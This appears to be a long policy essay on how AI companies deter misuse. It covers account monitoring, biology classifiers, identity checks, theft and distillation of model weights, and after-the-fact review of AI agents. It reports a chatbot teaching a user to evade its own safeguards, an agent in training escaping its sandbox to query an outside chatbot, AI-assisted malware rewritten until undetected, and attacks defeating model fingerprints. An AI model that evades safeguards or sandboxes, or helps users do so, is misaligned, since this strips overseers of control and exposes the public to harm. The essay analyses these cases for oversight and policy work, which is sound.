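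Random audits, like those that measured tax evasion in Denmark, would avoid this bias but would have to be very large. If one session in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample of 100,000 sessions would contain about one malicious session. An easier test is to have trusted testers imitate known kinds of misuse and count how many the monitors catch, though real offenders may be more inventive than the testers. Until companies publish such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether detection is good enough for sanctions to replace a restriction.

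### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI closed a user's ChatGPT account eight months before she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself.

According to a Canadian Press report carried by CP24 (2026), an automated system at OpenAI flagged a user's account in June 2025 and staff reviewed it. They banned the user but did not tell the police, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning" of violence. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that her posts described scenarios of gun violence and alarmed some of the staff. She also had a second account, despite OpenAI's systems for keeping banned users out, and the company found it only after the police had released her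 name.

*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. Refusals may also have failed. An American journalist who revealed some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT learned that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

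Losing an account could not deter someone who was prepared to die. It did not take away her ability to attack either, because she had another account and did not need a chatbot to fire a gun. Detection could have saved lives only if it led someone to intervene. The police would have had eight months to do so, but it is impossible to know whether they would have found grounds to act.

OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government that, under its revised rules, it would now report the June 2025 account to the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, replied that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for a national minimum. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town, but Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. The province has since sued the company in California (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI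 refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not disclose how many led to arrests, how many concerned specific people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

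OpenAI did link to a report of an arrest in Brazil. A 36-year-old farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from his son. He denies guilt. If the police did prevent a murder, monitoring worked as well as it can. But the dates imply that he was arrested in June, before the quarter OpenAI was describing, so the case is not evidence of what became of those 200 referrals.

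In the same announcement, OpenAI responded to the failure of monitoring with new restrictions as well as more reporting. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation with someone who remains fixated on hurting another person.

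### The cost to privacy

Monitoring, unlike a fine, burdens everyone who uses the model, because the company has to scan harmless conversations to find the dangerous ones, and a stranger may read some of them. People use chatbots to discuss illness, marriage and violent thoughts that they will never act on. If they expect the company to report them to the police, some will stop asking for help.

OpenAI gave a related reason for its old threshold. According to the website Seekyoursounds, the company avoids reporting too readily because an unexpected police visit can be distressing. An example with invented figures shows how hard the choice is. Suppose that 10,000 users a year write things that alarm a reviewer, that five of them will attack somebody, and that the police can prevent 40% of the attacks they hear about. Referring all 10,000 users would prevent two attacks, or one for every 5,000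 referrals. A stricter rule might refer 200 users, including two of the five attackers, and prevent 0.8 attacks on average, or one for every 250 referrals. Moving from the strict rule to the broad one would require about 8,200 extra referrals for each additional attack prevented.

Some people would accept that tradeoff to prevent a school shooting. But the police could not investigate 10,000 cases as carefully as 200, so the broad rule would probably prevent fewer attacks than calculated here.

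The threshold for reporting users can be lower where the evidence is clearer. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and software can recognize known images without guessing what a user intends. Threats of violence require much more judgement, so the kind of legal minimum Eby wants would be harder to write.

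Others may also want to read records kept for catching offenders. In the same six months, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that investigators received only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. Handing over the replies would have given a fairer picture, but it would also have disclosed more.

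Some services avoid these problems by keeping no record of conversations (zero data retention). This protects the privacy of a hospital's patients, but it also makes misuse harder to detect. The covert platform whose operator Anthropic banned in May used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic concludes that providing advanced biological help safely requires keeping some data.

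A restriction can be less intrusive than monitoring. An automated filter can block a request without storing it or showing it to anyone, so a person who values privacy may prefer more refusals to having their requests monitored.

### What companies block in advance

AI companies do not rely on bans alone to prevent misuse in biology. One reason is that a user who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous will still know it after losing the account. A company can stop a fraud after the tenth message, but in this case it has to step in before the model answers, which is an upfront restriction.

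Anthropic uses a classifier to block high-risk biological requests, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards that cover much research with both medical and military uses. These safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, according to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A student whose innocent question triggers the filter can therefore still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, so false alarms do less harm than they would if the model refused.

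The covert research platform allows a rare comparison of a ban and a block used against the same people. Anthropic first noticed the platform when the classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The ban that followed lasted only days. The classifier was harder to defeat, so the operator sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. The block was incomplete, since Claude still helped edit documents about the research, but it achieved more than the ban.

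In a second case, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers protected the better ones, and Anthropic estimates that the weakest models provided mostly clerical help. The company does not accuse these scientists of intending harm, since the same research could help detect a coming pandemic. These estimates are Anthropic's judgements of its own safeguards, based on the users it noticed.

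Both cases show the limits of a restriction that only one company applies. It pushes determined users towards competitors and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a restriction may still be worth having if those alternatives are less capable.

Blocking also becomes less useful as harmful and beneficial requests become harder to tell apart. In two further cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The classifier allowed most of this work by design, because Anthropic had aimed it at known weapons that a novice might try to copy. Blocking everything related to toxins would also have stopped useful medical research, since these compounds can become either poisons or painkillers.

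In computer security, harmful and useful requests overlap even more, because people defending a network need to know how an attacker would get in. Guru and colleagues describe filters on Anthropic's most capable models that immediately block requests for help with clearly prohibited tasks, such as developing software for extortion or stealing data in bulk. Such filters can act during a three-hour attack, while human reviewers may not respond in time.

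Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, a more powerful related model, up to August 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the filters work, because the public had been able to use Fable for less than three months and could not use Mythos at all.

### Access for people who identify themselves

A company can answer a request only for people who have shown who they are and why they need the help, rather than blocking it or answering it for everyone. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals continue their work when it involves riskier requests that attackers might also make. In biology, Anthropic now considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities.

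Verifying users' professional identities is an upfront restriction, but much of its value comes from making later sanctions work. Suppose a company detects half of all serious misuse. If it can identify 10% of the detected offenders who use anonymous accounts, an offender has a 5% chance of facing more than a ban. If prosecution and the loss of a career are as bad as losing $50,000, the expected sanction is $2,500, too little to deter a $5,000 fraud. If the company can identify 80% of detected offenders among verified users, the chance rises to 40% and the expected sanction to $20,000. Verification also makes bans last longer, because getting a new professional identity is harder than getting a new email address.

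Thieves can undo this advantage. As Anthropic notes, when someone uses a stolen key, the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. A stolen verified account would be worse than an anonymous one, because investigators would be confident that an innocent person was responsible. Criminals are already looking for such access. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed.

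Identity checks also do little to stop someone with a respectable position and a government's support. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution, and the toxin projects were part of national research programmes. A company would have to judge the user's institution and purpose as well as their identity, and it may not be competent to do so. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may fail the check although they would have done no harm, but excluding them does less harm than refusing everyone.

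### When a limit is worth its cost

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell list measures that could stop misuse at each step leading to harm, a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. Measures that limit a model's capabilities tend to hinder legitimate users as well as misusers, and may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They therefore consider such limits warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

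They apply the test to models that predict new toxins, create harmful fake images, or write spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to one person. Toxins meet the conditions for restriction better than phishing does. A new poison could kill many people, and few users need a model that designs one. A single phishing message usually does limited damage, and email filters and banks can stop some of it. Phishing also relies on the ability to write a convincing letter, which no company could remove without making the model useless.

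In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the defence against misuse should sit outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, they argue, so the main protection has to come later, from email scanners and other security measures. Like Curl and Rozenshtein, they prefer strengthening society's defences, which they call resilience, to keeping capabilities out of the wrong hands. They argue that controls on access concentrate power in a few companies and leave society fragile if the controls fail.

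The dating apps support their argument, because no single conversation revealed the fraud. Resilience in that case might mean that app stores investigate new publishers and payment firms refund victims. Monitoring contributes to this resilience when AI companies share what they find. The biology cases fit the argument less well. AI companies can block a few very dangerous kinds of request without knowing the user's intentions if hardly anyone has a good reason to make them, and a society cannot easily absorb the harm from a pandemic.

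Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that society should prepare for a new AI capability before it spreads, instead of counting on permanent control. Only a few companies have a capability when it first appears, but the cost of reproducing it soon falls until many others have it too. Toner calls the period in between an "adaptation buffer". On this view, a limit on a hosted model can be worthwhile even though it will eventually stop working, if somebody builds defences in the meantime.

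The buffer may be short. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign, probably run by a state, in which AI did much of the work by itself. By September 2026, it had found attackers of every class it investigated, including lone individuals, operating this way. Ten months is enough time to repair many software flaws, though not for every organization to install the repairs. Developing a vaccine or improving the ventilation in public buildings takes much longer, so limits on biology would have to last longer than limits on hacking to serve the same purpose.

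## Can the threat of punishment protect model weights?

Refusals, filters and account bans all depend on the model staying on the company's computers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters or the risk of a ban, and can train it further until it stops refusing.

Punishment can protect model weights only if the threat of it stops people from trying to steal them, and that depends on who they are. Imprisoning a thief afterward doesn't undo the harm, because stolen weights can't be reliably recovered the way a stolen painting can. The thief may have made more copies, which cost almost nothing, and nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted. The company may not even notice the theft, since the thief takes a complete copy and leaves the original behind.

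### Employees

Employees should be the easiest potential thieves to deter, because their employer knows who they are, they usually live where the police can arrest them, and they have careers to lose.

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, but not the models' weights. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said that Ding uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. By then he had founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

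In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

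The seven remaining counts each carried up to 10 years in prison. Ding received a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and an order to repay more than $189,000. Business Today also reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

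The case shows that an insider can be caught and convicted, which may deter other engineers. But the authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload. If the files had been weights, that would have been more than enough time to copy them to another country and use them.

OpenAI reacted much faster to a suspected insider in 2026. Around 30 September, it found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room, a few days after someone put it there. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company used its own AI models to help identify a suspect, the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, and gradually cut off his access. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

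The authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors say he had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In requesting his release, his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over (both filings are described in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). A judge agreed in November to release him on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

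If the prosecutors are right about the flight, they acted three days before it. The courts can reach an employee only while he or she is in the country, so the threat of prison is much weaker for someone who plans to leave before the employer notices anything.

### Criminals and states

Investigators often know a criminal group only by its aliases. Anthropic describes several hackers it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One used the names MeowSHA, frkoo and blazespider. Anthropic could tell that the hacker spoke French, but it does not give a real name.

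The group has already stolen more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. A model with a trillion weights is about that size if each weight takes up one byte. Extortion would also be especially dangerous with weights. If a company refused to pay, the extortionists might publish its model for anyone to download, and arresting them afterwards would not help.

Courts often cannot punish state hackers, even when investigators identify them. Anthropic links one campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the United States attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware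 and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic could end the hackers' access to Claude, but it could not recover the drone software.

A government can instead punish those who profit from a theft. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This could hurt a fund that wants American investors, but it would have little effect on an intelligence agency.

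### What the penalties are worth

The Economic Espionage Act is the main American law against stealing trade secrets. It allows up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine for each count of economic espionage, or theft that the thief intends or knows will benefit a foreign government. For each count of ordinary trade-secret theft, the maximum is 10 years and, in Ding's case, a fine of $250,000.

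Suppose a model cost $1 billion to develop, and a buyer offers $20 million for a copy, with the money paid where no court can seize it. The table uses hypothetical probabilities of punishment to show how large a penalty would have to be to outweigh the payment.

| Thief | Theft noticed | Thief identified | Thief within reach | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 50% | 90% | 80% | 36% | $56 million |
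| Criminal group | 50% | 30% | 40% | 6% | $333 million |
| State hackers | 50% | 70% | 1% | 0.35% | $5.7 billion |

If an employee considers a year in prison as bad as losing $2 million, the maximum penalty for one count of espionage is equivalent to losing $35 million, less than the $56 million needed. A sentence like Ding's is equivalent to losing a little over $2 million. At a 36% chance of punishment, it would deter the employee only from offers below about $800,000. Losing a well-paid career may matter more than the sentence. If that loss adds another $10 million, the employee would turn down offers below about $4.4 million, which is still far less than a buyer might pay for a $1 billion model.

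The Act punishes organizations more severely, with fines of up to three times what the secret was worth to them, including the development costs they avoided. A company that gained $1 billion from stolen weights could owe $3 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of having to pay were greater than one in three. Those odds are plausible for a company with offices and customers in the United States, but not for one with neither.

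### Security in advance

Security restricts theft in advance, and it hinders legitimate users less than most other restrictions do. Hardly anyone outside a company has a legitimate need for the weights of a model it has kept private, whereas a filter on biology questions gets in the way of honest students. The burden of security falls mainly on the company, which has to pay for the protection and work more slowly.

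Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm, and better security would lower the yearly chance of one from 5% to 1%. That would avert $400 million of expected harm a year, so under the earlier test the security is worth having if it costs less than that. Because *C* includes few lost benefits to the public, security is often worth adding even where sanctions already deter most employees.

In 2024 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report defines five security levels by the kinds of attacker each should usually be able to stop.

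| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The threat of punishment can support security at the first three levels, where at least some attackers fear arrest. At levels 4 and 5 it adds very little, so protecting the weights depends almost entirely on security. RAND judged that reaching level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

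Companies have added protection since then, but not enough to claim the highest levels. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes how OpenAI introduced fingerprint scanners and moved proprietary technology to computers without internet connections. Anthropic announced stricter security in May 2025, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not claim to be able to stop a state that specifically targeted it, or a sophisticated insider. This is roughly level 3, but without protection against some insiders. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because publishing detailed defences would help attackers.

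Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which makes later detection more useful. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at a billion bits per second, and more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. A security team that needs a day to notice and investigate a strange transfer would be too late at the faster speed, but at the slower one it could interrupt the theft with about nine-tenths of the file still uncopied, and the thief could do little with the part already copied. The limit doesn't help if an employee carries the weights out on a disk, so companies also restrict who can access them. Anthropic requires a second person to authorize access.

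### Recognizing a stolen model

A thief who wants to make money from a model usually has to let customers use it, which gives the original owner a chance to recognize it. Before any theft, the owner can plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. If a competitor's model later gives the same answer, it is probably a copy. The owner can also look for similarities that nobody planted, such as word choice. A copy tends to choose the same words as the original even after some retraining, whereas separately developed models often choose different ones.

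In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena tested this second method on more than 600 models by comparing their answers to questions, without looking at any weights. The test identified 80% to 90% of the models derived from another model, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. But the models were small, and their makers had not tried to hide their origins. If stolen models are much rarer than derived models were in the test, a larger share of matches will be false. A match therefore works better as grounds for asking a court to order an inspection of the weights than as proof of theft.

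Planted fingerprints also do poorly against deliberate attacks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues got past all ten recent methods they attacked while keeping the models useful. A thief might, for example, filter out answers that look like a response to a secret question.

Even a reliable match between a competitor's model and the original shows only that the two are related. The competitor might have stolen the weights, trained on the original model's answers, or bought the model from someone who had done either. If the owner can prove theft, it can sue, ask cloud companies to stop hosting the copy, and ask governments to keep it off the market. That would make stolen weights less valuable to a company that needs customers. But if an intelligence agency used the model only in secret, the owner would have nothing to test.

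### Distillation takes time

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a competitor copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American AI companies object when others use fake accounts to distill their models.

Distillation is easier to interrupt than a theft of weights because it takes weeks and leaves a record on the victim's own computers. The following counts of exchanges with Claude (a request and its answer) come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and its September report.

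| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

At its peak, Alibaba collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and even at that rate, 151 million exchanges would have taken about 50 days. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. Stopping such a campaign partway does some good because the competitor gets only part of the training data it wanted.

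A single request may look harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step. The pattern becomes clear only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic used technical records to trace accounts to particular companies, and in Moonshot's case the records matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic could therefore identify who was responsible much better than victims of anonymous hackers usually can.

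But detection did not end the campaigns. In June 2026 Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. If that count was complete, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, so most of the copying happened after Anthropic knew about it. However, the first count may have missed many exchanges.

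Banning accounts does little to deter distillation because new accounts are cheap. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February used about 24,000 fake accounts for 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. If Anthropic had caught each account after half as many exchanges, the distillers would have needed about 48,000 accounts. At an assumed $20 per account, their cost would have risen from $480,000 to $960,000. A large company can easily afford that for a better model.

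Some distillers also collect answers to real customers' questions, which are hard to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic found that data vendors had sold SenseTime records of other people's conversations with Claude. In ten days, Moonshot used 5,380 fake accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude. It showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them, and saved at least some of the answers for training.

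Making the answers less useful for training may work better. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary is less valuable to a competitor. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. In the biology cases, too, a block achieved more than a ban but pushed people elsewhere.

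The NSA, CISA and FBI's September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, goes further by recommending that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Banned distillers know they need new accounts, but they may not notice slightly worse answers, which could spoil their training data. However, the advisory warns that some distillers already check for such countermeasures. Wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing why, so they would have no reason to appeal. The advisory also finds that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, so the safeguards that discouraged Zhipu did not stop everyone.

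### Sanctions for distillation

Governments have more ways to punish the distillers than to punish a spy, because the distillers are known companies with assets and ambitions abroad. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that private defences cannot change the incentives of Chinese AI companies, which gain a great deal from distillation and lose very little if caught.

In April 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible for such theft and publish a list. Officials would then decide whether to add each company to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to the companies on it. The president could also freeze a company's property in the United States. In a White House memo the day after the vote, the administration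 promised to share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese AI company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

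Just Security argues that letting the president decide whether to freeze a company's property is useful because the United States can offer not to do it if the company stops. But research on deterrence suggests that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its size. A company that has seen accusations in February, June and September without any penalty may reasonably doubt that one will follow. An automatic penalty would be more certain but would leave less room to bargain.

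Sanctions would also hurt some American firms. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and businesses with products built on Chinese models might not know whether they could keep using them. China's commerce ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and it has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, so the dispute is about permission and fraud. That makes distillation harder to punish than theft of a secret file, since the distiller copies only answers that the company's own model gave it.

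### When the developer gives the weights away

Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then study the model, adapt it, or run it without sending private data to a company, and users don't depend on the developer to keep a service running. Publication is usually lawful, but like theft, it cannot be undone. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, cut off their access, or fix a dangerous fault in a copy they have already downloaded.

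Cloud companies could still watch for some misuse, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own and many users will rent it. But a determined offender can choose a company that doesn't monitor its customers, or buy the hardware.

Publishing a distilled model's weights can also make the distillation impossible to reverse. Kimi K3, which the American agencies say Moonshot trained partly on Claude's answers, is an open-weight model. A distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that it can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

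A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to impose any restriction beforehand. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. The new model is still much more useful than the old one to someone who wants to attack a computer network.

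Hacking may be an especially hard ability to remove, because a model that is good with software can work out much of the rest. Removing dangerous knowledge of biology looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a small model's training data, which did not noticeably harm its other abilities. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject even after they trained it on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. But it could still use dangerous information supplied along with a question, for example by a search engine.

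According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot waited 12 days before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. While a model is available only through its developer's service, the developer can see how people misuse it, ban those who do, and still decide to keep the weights private. Twelve days is little time to learn about rare misuse. A delay of several months would reveal more, but researchers and businesses would have to wait. The longer delay would be worthwhile only if the developer were prepared to cancel publication because of what it found.

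## Can the actions of AI agents be reviewed afterwards instead of approved in advance?

A company that runs an AI agent on its own computers can watch the agent and stop it, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The company can have a person approve every action in advance, or let the agent work all day and have someone read the record in the evening. Checking an agent's work is useful even if agents don't respond to penalties, because it lets people interrupt harm and repair it.

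Reviewing an AI agent's actions afterwards can be enough if people can undo its mistakes, notice them in time and trust the record of what it did. It is not enough for irreversible actions.

### Four ways to check an agent

When actions need advance approval, the agent proposes each one and waits for a person to approve it. If the agent takes 600 actions a day and the person needs 20 seconds to judge each one, approval takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of that person's day. The agent is also idle whenever the person is asleep or in a meeting.

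With automatic blocking, software checks each proposed action against a set of rules and refuses the forbidden ones. This usually takes very little time, but somebody has to write the rules and deal with actions refused by mistake.

With live monitoring, the agent acts without waiting for approval while software checks for trouble. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity, AI reviewers and investigators examine what the detectors flag, and people respond to what remains. As with the flags on users' accounts, repeated checks keep false alarms from overwhelming the staff. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

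With log review, somebody reads all or part of the record after the agent has finished.

| Method | Delay to the work | Main cost | Harm before anyone responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Seconds to hours per action | Reviewers' time | None, if the reviewer judges correctly |
| Automatic blocking | Usually very short | Writing rules, correcting wrongful refusals | None from actions that the rules cover |
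| Live monitoring | None until an alert | Computing power, staff on call | Whatever happens in minutes or hours |
| Log review | None | Reading the record | Whatever happens in hours, days or weeks |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) draws its main distinction between intercepting an action before it runs, which can prevent a violation, and reading the log afterwards, which can only reveal one. Approval and blocking are both forms of interception. A live monitor that reacts after an action cannot prevent that action but may be able to prevent the next one. The paper treats log review as a fallback for organisations that cannot intercept actions, such as those that rent an agent from a supplier who provides only logs. Even then, what the logs reveal can determine whether the agent may start another task.

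Judging each action separately can miss the danger. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless on their own, but an agent that reads confidential data and then emails an outsider may be leaking it. Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose rules that take account of what the agent has already done. When an agent tries to send something outside the organisation, one of their rules divides the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed by the highest possible rating. The scheme treats the result as the probability of a violation. An email scores 0 if the agent has accessed nothing sensitive, and 0.8, or an 80% chance of a violation, if it has read a file rated 4 out of 5.

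When several rules apply, the scheme combines their scores π₁, π₂ and so on into the chance that the action breaks at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

Scores of 0.8 and 0.1 combine to give 0.82. The organisation then decides at what score the software should stop the agent or ask a person. The goal is to get as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a set limit, since blocking every action would prevent all violations but leave the agent unable to finish any work.

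The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It acknowledges that interception works only while the agent stays inside the environment the software controls. That assumption failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### How much harm happens before a response

For any check that comes after the action, a simple relation gives the approximate damage:

harm before response ≈ rate of harm × time to detect and stop.

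If an agent's mistakes cost $100 an hour and people take three hours to stop it, the harm is $300. Those three hours include the time to notice the problem, decide that it is real and stop the agent, so a delay at any step increases the harm.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why quick detection may achieve little by itself. An agent in training reached the public internet from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

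The agent therefore had about 162 minutes to act. Detecting it twice as fast would have cut that by six minutes, while stopping it within a minute of the acknowledgement would have cut it by about 146.

OpenAI has since described a system that can do this. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if Control Room itself fails. Two days before the September incident, the governor of California had ordered state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most powerful models and to check regularly that it works. Without regular checks, a company may not discover that its switch is broken until it needs it. Stan also reports experts' doubts that a switch would be enough, since large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them.

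Deciding whether to stop an agent can take longer than stopping it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first flagging something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they cannot. An agent could keep going for an hour even if everyone met these targets. But the rule at least makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, which makes sense where a needless pause does much less harm than a missed attack.

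The relation assumes that harm accumulates steadily, but a computer worm that keeps doubling does far more damage in its second hour than in its first, and a bank transfer does all its damage at once. The relation also leaves out repair, which can matter more than speed.

### A deleted file and a payment

Suppose an agent is clearing out old documents and mistakenly deletes 40 useful files an hour. Recreating each file would take $50 worth of staff time, so the agent causes $2,000 of harm an hour. A live monitor that stops the agent after 15 minutes limits the loss to 10 files, or $500. If somebody reviews the log only at the end of an eight-hour day, the company loses 320 files, or $16,000.

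Now suppose the company has backups, and an employee can restore all 320 files in two hours at a cost of $100. The live monitor would then save less than $100, so evening review is probably enough.

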